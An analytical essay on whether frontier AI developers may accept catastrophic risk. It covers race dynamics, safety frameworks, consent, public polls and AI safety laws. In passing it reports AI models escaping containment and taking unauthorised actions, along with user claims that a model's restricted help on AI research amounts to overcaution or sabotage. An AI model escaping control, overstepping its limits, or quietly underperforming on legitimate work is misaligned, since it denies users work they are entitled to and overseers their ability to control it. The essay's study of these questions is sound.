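Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to learn from small failures. A series of incidents that became more serious or harder to detect despite each round of fixes would be evidence against this view. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI's containment failed again within three months of the July attack, but its monitors caught the September escape within minutes and the known harm was much smaller.

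Even a long run of successes might not persuade people who fear superintelligence, because every success would involve a model that couldn't defeat its safeguards or didn't try.

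## Does restraint by one developer reduce the risk?

A developer that cannot show it could control its next model may still argue that stopping alone would make a catastrophe more likely, because less careful rivals would carry on and reach dangerous abilities first. Coxon attributed this belief to his former colleagues at Anthropic. The table uses invented chances of catastrophe in a world with two developers, one careful and one careless.

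| | Careless company continues | Careless company pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful company continues** | 10% | 4% |
| **Careful company pauses** | 15% | 1% |

If the careless company will continue whatever happens, the careful one lowers the risk from 15% to 10% by continuing too. It might find safety methods that its rival can copy, or have more influence over regulation than a company that had dropped out. But the risk is lowest if both stop, so a good deal depends on how the rival would respond. Let *q* be the chance that the careless company pauses if the careful one does. The risk after pausing is then

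15% × (1 − *q*) + 1% × *q*,

which is below 10% when *q* is more than 5/14, or about 36%. A company that sees a 10% chance of its rival following should keep going, and one that sees a 50% chance should stop.

Scribner described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma" because all the companies would gain from a general slowdown, but any one that stopped by itself might be overtaken. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, however, each side does better by continuing even when the other has stopped. A careful company that wanted only to avoid catastrophe would not face that dilemma, because the risk is lower if it pauses alongside its rival (1%) than if it continues alone (4%). It would face one if it thought being ahead was worth the extra three percentage points of risk. A company that would stop if others did needs only a reliable way to check that they have, but one that would use a rival's pause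 to get ahead would stop only if it faced a penalty for continuing.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the company making it is safer than its rivals. If five companies each continue because each thinks it is the safest, at least four are wrong, and all five race. The argument also assumes that the careful company stays careful. If it has to cut its testing short to keep up, the 10% in the table could rise to 15%, and its staying in the race would not reduce the risk.

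A third assumption is that the careless company's speed doesn't depend on the careful one. Critics reply that each company's racing makes the others race. A leader shows its rivals which methods work, and its success attracts investors to the whole industry. Anthropic's share-sale prospectus gives this reply some support. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. Any rival that believes this has the same reason to hurry.

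The reply is strongest when there are only two or three serious competitors. If one of a dozen companies racing for customers drops out, the other 11 still have to compete with one another.

Restraint can also fail because customers go elsewhere. In November 2026, a spokesman said Anthropic had limited some AI research skills when it trained its Claude Fable 5.2 model, but denied that the company degrades answers about AI research as it serves them. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that one user, Pietro Schirano, became so annoyed with Claude's help on machine-learning research that he built a tool to send the work to other models. One user's complaint is weak evidence of how often customers switch, but the effect could be large. If rivals' models do four-fifths of the work that one company's model won't do, the restriction prevents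 only a fifth of it.

### What companies promised at Seoul

If all companies accept the same limit, none of them falls behind the others by doing so. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers agreed to define the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. These commitments were voluntary, and each company could choose its own limit.

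The companies were to explain their limits in frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks published by late 2025 from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

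Scores for risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, were lower still, at 22% for Meta, 16% for OpenAI, 13% for xAI and below 10% for the others. No company stated a limit that combined the severity of a harm with its probability, so none had the kind of risk threshold that nuclear regulators use. None described a process for choosing its limit either. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index of AI companies' safety practices also compared the frameworks and shows what they contained instead.

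| Company | Limit in its 2025 framework | What the limit lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Levels of ability in weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research | An explanation of how Anthropic chose the levels |
| OpenAI | Abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An acceptable probability |
| Google DeepMind | Abilities that bring a "heightened risk of severe harm" | A definition of those words, and any limit on risk from misaligned models |
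| Meta | A model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Any duty to stop if other models could enable it too |
| xAI | Answering 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, or being dishonest in half the cases on a test of honesty | A link between the test scores and real disasters |

xAI's limits are the only ones in the table that an outsider could check with a simple count. But its limit for loss of control would allow a model that was dishonest 49% of the time on the test, and the Future of Life Institute found that neither limit was tied to a particular danger or safeguard. A precise number can still be a poor limit.

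Promises to stop were also weak. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI reached 50% for a commitment to halt development if their safeguards were inadequate, and xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down. Executives had the final decision at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Companies could also change the limits. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and in August it published a final framework without them. Google DeepMind's framework had defined one threshold as speeding up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. The next version of the framework replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is much harder to test.

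SaferAI's researchers assessed documents rather than conduct, so a company with good private practices could score badly. They had also helped write the framework that came third, which belongs to the Emirati company G42. Some scores were low because the standard, borrowed from much older industries, requires methods that nobody has yet developed for AI. Missing methods don't explain every low score, because a framework that combined the best existing provision on each criterion would have scored 54%. Competition doesn't fully excuse a company for leaving out a commitment that a competitor has already made.

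### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Several frameworks limit marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, instead of total risk. If criminals can already get the same help from another model, withholding a new one prevents little crime and deprives honest users of its benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this idea to open-weight models, which anyone can download. It recommends the strictest checks for models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter checks for models well below them.

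Much depends on the baseline a developer compares its model with. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. European transport regulators make a similar comparison when they require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. This requirement prevents risk from increasing with each new system, but risk can keep rising if each AI model is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last.

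Suppose the first model carries a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and a rule allows each new model to be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest already available. After 50 increases of 10%, the permitted risk is about 117 times as high (1.1⁵⁰), or roughly 1 in 850 a year, although no company has broken the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of such exponential growth and advises against comparing a model only with other available models.

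Total risk can rise even when every company calculates its marginal risk correctly. For example, two companies' models might each give terrorists the same help, creating a 5% chance of disaster whether one model is released or both are. Each company can truthfully argue that its release adds no risk given the other's, but the 5% risk would disappear if neither company released its model.

Open models make the baseline risk harder to reduce later, because their developers can't withdraw them if they turn out to be dangerous. An open model therefore adds risk even if it is no more capable than an existing closed one.

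Some companies' frameworks let them take rivals' behaviour into account. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. OpenAI had a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one in September 2025 that let it consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to deploy a model.

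The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has defended this kind of flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals were less strict. But these clauses let the least careful company set the standard for the rest. They also weaken the case for keeping a careful company in the race, because a company that lowers its safeguards to match its rivals no longer counts as the careful company in the table.

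### Pauses and policy changes in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version it published that month no longer promised to pause on its own. In June, according to *OpenAI和Anthropic罕见联手* (闻乐, 2026), Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development.

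In July, about 1,200 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked for help in creating that option. It said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate halt. The signatories included Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and both companies supported the request. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing these tools without waiting for the government.

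Both companies stopped some work on their own after their models took unauthorised actions. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). Anthropic also paused some training, and Scribner reported in early September that work at both companies had resumed with new safeguards. OpenAI paused again after the September escape, from 20 September to 1 October.

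These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a week or two without losing its place. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But short pauses are little evidence that a company could stop for six months or a year, which would give a rival time to overtake it. In each case, the company itself decided when the problem was fixed.

In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Five days earlier, METR had estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 2025 policy had a comparable threshold, backed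 by a commitment to pause that might have mattered at this point, but that commitment was no longer in place by November. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and called the company "not a safe AI company". The organisers also objected to the February policy change and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN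 #86*). The signatories included Tegmark and Yampolskiy, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

Some signatories have competing interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI. The charge that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair if it refers to the February change, because the company published extensive reasons for it, as SaferAI's researchers noted. The charge of racing is harder to dismiss, given what the company told investors.

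Anthropic's best defence is the race argument, which requires only that the company be safer than its rivals. Anthropic's framework scored highest in SaferAI's evaluation, though only one point above OpenAI's. But a company can be safer than all its competitors and still be unsafe.

### Agreements between competitors

A company that stops alone may fall behind, so an agreement to stop together seems the obvious solution. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. But these endorsements were not an agreement, and none of the companies could be sure what the others would do.

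American antitrust law makes a firmer agreement risky. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because this can leave customers with higher prices and worse products. A company may delay a model on its own, but a joint promise to delay could be illegal even if the motive is safety.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement through their public support for a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the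 antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

Antitrust guidance might be enough for companies to share test results or warn one another about a dangerous flaw. It is less likely to protect an agreement about when to train or release a model, which is what developers would need if the race argument is right. A company could instead announce that it will pause if its main rivals do. That would reassure a rival that wants to stop, but a court might see it as an invitation to collude. If a legislature ordered every developer to pause, the companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement among themselves. The antitrust problem therefore supports regulation at least as much as it supports an exemption.

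### Competition with China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and many opponents of a slowdown argue that China would take the lead. Published safety policies offer little reassurance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, and that Zhipu AI (Z.ai) had signed the commitments but not published a framework. These companies may take precautions they don't disclose, but outsiders can't compare those precautions with a stated limit.

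How long American companies could safely pause together depends on their lead over Chinese developers. If the lead were six months, a pause of up to six months would not let Chinese developers overtake them. The pause could last longer if Chinese developers make some of their progress by copying American models, because it would slow them down too. Beyond that, the United States would need China to slow down as well, and each government would need a way to check that the other was doing so. The two governments began talks on AI in 2026.

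The argument about China also depends on which danger a developer has in mind. Who builds powerful AI first matters a great deal if the fear is that a hostile government will use it as a weapon. But if nobody can control it, an American superintelligence could kill everyone as easily as a Chinese one. Getting there first then helps only if the leader uses its lead to solve the control problem, which it can't do if slowing down for that work would let a rival overtake it.

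## Who may accept the risk for everyone, and what the public says

The consent argument holds that a developer has no right to risk everyone's lives without their permission. People may risk their own lives, as climbers do, or someone else's with that person's permission, as surgeons do. A developer that takes a 10% chance of killing everyone risks eight billion lives, and hardly anyone has given it permission. If an American company and a Chinese one race to build superintelligence and lose control of it, people in Brazil and Kenya will die too, although they had no say in the race.

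The argument holds even if the gamble is a good one. Even if building superintelligence is like Bostrom's risky heart surgery, a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however sure the surgeon is that the operation is in the patient's interest. An expected-value calculation can show, at most, that people would be wise to agree. Using a chatbot isn't agreement either, because a customer who accepts the terms of service for one model has not accepted the risk of training the next. People who have never used AI face the same risk.

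### Why unanimous consent asks too much

Governments accept risks on their citizens' behalf all the time. When a regulator lets a nuclear reactor run, neighbours who voted against it also bear the risk. If every exposed person had to agree, a single objector could stop any power station, airport or road. Under that rule, if one person in a million objected to advanced AI, 8,000 people would each have a veto.

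The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. He found no obvious place to draw the line. As an alternative, he considered allowing a risky activity if whoever carries it out compensates the people at risk. A developer can't compensate anyone after extinction, but in principle it could pay them beforehand. American agencies value preventing one death at $10 million, so compensation for a 10% risk of death would be $1 million a person. Paying every American would cost about $340 trillion, roughly three times the world's yearly output.

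The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a less demanding rule in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk, but that right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system that works to the person's advantage. Driving may pass this test, since drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. AI might pass if everyone shared in its benefits, but nobody has yet promised that. Shareholders would receive the profits first, although everyone would face the same chance of extinction.

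Stopping AI also affects people who haven't agreed to it, such as people with a fatal illness if a ban delays a cure. Supporters of the consent argument can answer that killing people is worse than failing to save them, which is why a surgeon may not take one patient's organs to save five others. But a ban goes beyond failing to save people, because it prevents others from working on the cure.

These replies show that unanimous consent is too strict a requirement, but they don't show that a company may make the decision. A more modest consent argument is that whoever accepts the risk should be accountable to the people who bear it. An elected government therefore has a better claim to decide than a chief executive. But the American and Chinese governments together govern only about a fifth of the world's people, and neither has the authority to accept a risk of extinction for the rest. An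 international agreement would come closer to providing that authority. Governments have made such decisions alone before, as the United States did when it tested the first atomic bomb in secret, but that doesn't show they had the right to.

### Chosen risks and imposed risks

Risk researchers have tried to measure how much the lack of choice matters to people. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr inferred what risks people tolerate from what they already do. He compared the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as skiing, smoking, flying and using electricity with the benefits people got from them. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from an activity they choose as from one that others impose on them. He also concluded that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of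 the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

Starr noticed that the hourly risk of death in sports was close to the hourly risk of death from disease. Hubinger's figure for the risk from AI, 10% within a decade or about 1.05% a year, is also close to the ordinary death rate, so the hourly risk is about the same as for the sports in Starr's data. However, people spend only a few hours a year skiing, while they would face the risk from AI all the time. Dividing the annual figure by 1,000 gives a limit for imposed risks of about 1 in 100,000 a year.

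That number deserves little trust. Starr assumed that people find acceptable whatever risks they put up with, though they may not know the risk or may have no alternative. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed his data in 1975 and got different results. British regulators also make a much smaller allowance for choice. Their upper limit on risk is only ten times as strict for the public as for workers. Starr's view that public values belong in the analysis has lasted better. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts this view with the "arms race calculus" of today's AI technologists.

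For their 1978 study *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked volunteers in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The volunteers thought many of the existing risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption. They would also tolerate more risk from activities that were familiar or that people could control, so whether a risk was voluntary was only one of several things that mattered.

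Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) grouped these characteristics into two main factors. "Dread" covers risks that seem uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. "Unknown" covers risks that are new, hard to observe or slow to appear. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more strictly people wanted it regulated. Extinction by AI would score very high on both factors.

Later work also weakened this account. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg pointed out in 2000 that it had looked so successful partly because researchers had averaged people's ratings. When he used individual answers, the factors explained only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk.

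People also disagree about whether dread should influence policy. An economist might call it a bias that leads people to spend too much on preventing rare disasters. Slovic thought ordinary people make mistakes about risk but also care about things that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as fairness and catastrophe. Those broader concerns are hard to dismiss in the case of extinction, because a count of deaths leaves out the loss of humanity's future.

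### The polls of September 2026

American pollsters asked about these questions repeatedly in the weeks after Coxon's resignation. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Together, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covers the same poll, but the 26% who called the risk moderate aren't necessarily terrified.

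Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet "independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Quinnipiac also offered four options for the pace of development, and 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% chose to slow down.

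In the polls, more people want to slow AI than to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported this and also found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

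Most of the unease in these results predates the September warnings. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents to a survey on 17–23 February already thought so. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure". Among those who gave an opinion, Pew's figure was 75%.

### How the wording changes the answer

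Politico's pollster also asked people to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks, because AI was already "good enough", and continuing it, because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Pausing got 48% and continuing got 31%. The 48% is well above the 30% who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll, where people who wanted less drastic action could choose to slow down. The phrase "good enough" also gives respondents a reason to choose a pause.

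Other polls asked people to choose between caution and speed. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll described in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower. Support was lower when the cautious option was strict regulation. In August 2026, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59% wanted strict regulation because of the risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

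| Policy | Alternative in the question | Support for the policy | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI | Oppose | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| A careful approach | Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | Balara |
| Strict regulation | Minimal regulation | 59% | Rutgers |
| A pause, because AI is "good enough" | Continue for the benefits | 48% | The Express Tribune |
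| A stop until someone can evaluate safety | Slow down, or two other options | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Sampling error can't explain differences this large. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin of error is at most about 0.98/√*n*, which for Politico's 2,064 respondents is 2.2 percentage points. That margin covers only chance variation in who answered, not the effect of what the question led them to imagine.

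None of these questions tests whether people would support stopping if other countries went ahead. Fox's careful option didn't mention that China might take the lead as a result, so respondents could choose it while still hoping to stay ahead. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of respondents considered competing with China highly important, but they rated each goal separately and didn't have to choose between competing with China and controlling AI. When Fox News asked 1,002 voters in May 2026 whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, they split 51% to 49%. A direct question would ask people who support a pause whether they would still support it if China continued.

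"Until proven safe" is ambiguous as well. Quinnipiac's wording would let development resume once somebody could evaluate a system's safety, which is a lower bar than proving it safe. The *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". That requirement would still allow a company to train a dangerous model and use it internally.

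### Polls from campaigners

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The two figures total well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both, although a pause and slow development are different policies. Some may have been expressing general caution, and others may have expected the pause to be short.

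In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, asked voters to choose between policies in several pairs. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), says voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative. They also wanted companies to build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down and keep them under control. That is close to demanding proof of control, but it doesn't specify how strong the proof should be.

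YouGov polled 2,344 British adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. The poll found that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% supported outlawing AI smarter than humans.

In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely American voters about a bill proposed by Sanders and Casar that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until rules are in place. More than two-thirds agreed with it, according to Common Dreams, a left-wing news site. The question combined two policies, so the poll doesn't show how many people would support the ban without the pause.

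Campaigners who pay for polls choose questions they expect to do well. Their funding doesn't explain the support for safety standards, since Quinnipiac University found 86% support, but it is a more serious concern for the strictest measures. The Future of Life Institute found about twice as much support for a pause as Quinnipiac found for stopping, probably in part because only one of the polls offered the option to slow down.

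### How much risk people would accept

Polls about concern don't measure what risk people would tolerate. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled from 29 May to 3 June 2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Far larger shares expressed concern in September, perhaps because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% has good reason to be concerned but wouldn't call it likely.

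The Politico poll shows that some people may accept the risk. In it, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw that risk but did not choose a pause. Some of them may have been undecided, since 21% chose neither option. The rest either thought the benefits were worth the risk or doubted that a pause would help.

An Australian survey came closer to asking the public for a limit on risk. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel put the risk of commercial flight at 1 in 30 million and used expert forecasts to estimate that current AI development was 4,000 times riskier than the aviation standard.

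The survey shows that people expect AI to be very safe, but it doesn't establish 1 in 30 million as the public's limit. Most people know that flying is safe without knowing the figure. They may also expect AI to be as safe as flying without being willing to give up a cure for cancer to make it so. On the other hand, an airliner crash kills a few hundred people at most, so people might want a far stricter limit for extinction.

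A better study would offer people a trade, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction in return for a cure for most diseases, and then raise the risk until they refused. It could also compare building AI now with building it more safely in 20 years. Jones's models weigh similar trade-offs, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models what risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster growth. But in such models economists, rather than the public, choose the values.

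Asking the public for a number would have its own problems. People often respond to a 1 in 10,000 chance much as they do to a 1 in a million chance. The questionnaire can also limit their answers. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked for the likelihood of extinction on a slider that started at 0% and moved in steps of 1%, so nobody could enter a risk of 1 in 10,000.

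The choice of respondents can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a talk on AI risk at Harvard. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. The median among AI researchers was 5% on the original question, which the organisers had reworded slightly. People who attend such a talk are likely to be more worried than most.

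### What a poll can settle

Polls are good evidence of whether the public has already accepted the risk. In the United States it hasn't, at least on the terms developers now offer. Large majorities want outside standards, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's respondents most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies to decide how development proceeds, and the companies came fourth. None of these polls offers much support for a chief executive who claims to be accepting the risk on the public's behalf.

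They are much weaker evidence of what people would give up for safety. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and another 25% thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI that high. The title describes this second group as not caring, but they may have felt that their vote couldn't affect the risk, or worried more about next month's rent. Still, a legislator who expected voters to punish a vote against AI safety would have found little support for that view before September.

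Polls cannot measure the risk, since a majority can be wrong about whether a model will escape. A majority also cannot consent for everyone else. If 60% of Americans wanted to accept a 1% chance of extinction, the other 40% would still not have agreed, and nobody would have asked the rest of the world. A vote by an elected legislature has the same limitation. But legislators can hear evidence, bargain over conditions and lose their seats, while a poll respondent usually spends a few seconds on a question and faces no consequences for the answer.

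## What laws in force require developers to show

The European Union and three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. None of these laws requires a developer to prove to a regulator, before training or release, that people can control its model. The American laws require developers to publish their own safety standards and follow them. The European rules come closer to a burden of proof. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise not to go ahead with a model unless they have found its risks acceptable, though each company defines "acceptable" for itself.

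The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. In July 2025 it published a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 and that it also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

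| | EU Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, final text | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm covered** | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as California | Mass casualties or major property damage |
| **Who sets the acceptable level** | The developer, which must justify it | The developer | The developer | The developer |
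| **Main evidence** | Risk report to the EU's AI Office around release | Public report by release, and regular summaries on internal use | Same as California | Similar, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| **If the evidence is inadequate** | Signatories of the Code must not proceed | No duty to stop | No duty to stop | Auditors report failures to follow the framework |
| **Highest fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

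### What counts as harm

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to harm above the limits in the table. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

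SB 53 puts an accident that kills 51 people in the same legal category as human extinction. A societal-risk curve would allow a far lower probability of extinction than of the smaller accident, but SB 53 has no such scale. It also doesn't specify how likely a harm must be to count as "material". A developer could argue that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction isn't material, even though it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

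SB 53 is stricter on marginal risk than several companies' frameworks. It excludes information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if they can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous biological advice by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice, and the legal baseline for this kind of harm doesn't rise each time a company releases a riskier model.

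The EU's term is "systemic risk", and its definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The Code requires every signatory to assess four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission rejects the argument if the developer hasn't supported it well enough. The developer's burden of proof here concerns which rules apply to the model, not whether the model is safe.

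### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

For each systemic risk, a signatory of the Code normally defines measurable tiers of model capability, at least one of which must be above the model's current level. The signatory must explain why a model in a given tier is acceptable, and must judge the overall risk as well as each risk separately. Probability estimates are optional, and the Code sets no maximum probability.

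The Code also requires a safety margin, because a model may improve after testing, the tests may miss some of its abilities, and the safeguards may work less well than expected. Suppose a developer considers a model unacceptable if it can complete 60% of the tasks on a hacking test. If better tools have raised earlier models' scores by up to 15 percentage points after testing, the developer should treat 45% as the limit. It has a similar purpose to Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed safety arguments, but the developer chooses the size of the margin.

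California's SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish a frontier safety framework describing how they set their thresholds and respond when a model reaches them. They don't have to show that the thresholds are strict enough. They can loosen the thresholds if they publish the new framework and their reasons within 30 days. The final New York law has the same rule.

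A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine, which gives developers a reason to make vague promises. A promise to take "appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to stop training if a model scores 45% on a named test, which is easy to check.

### Two bills that set a standard for developers

In 2024, California nearly adopted SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. The bill originally relied on a "positive safety determination". Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety. A developer that could do so would have certified this to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury, and avoided most of the bill's other duties.

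A developer that couldn't rule out such a capability could still have trained the model, but only with safeguards that included the ability to shut it down completely, and only if no unreasonable risk remained. These rules came close to requiring proof of control before training, although the developer would have judged its own evidence.

Lawmakers later dropped the determination. The final bill kept the shutdown requirement, required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, and barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. A duty of care lets a court judge a developer by a standard the developer didn't write. But in a lawsuit, the state would normally have had to prove that the developer was careless, which would have moved much of the burden of proof back to the government.

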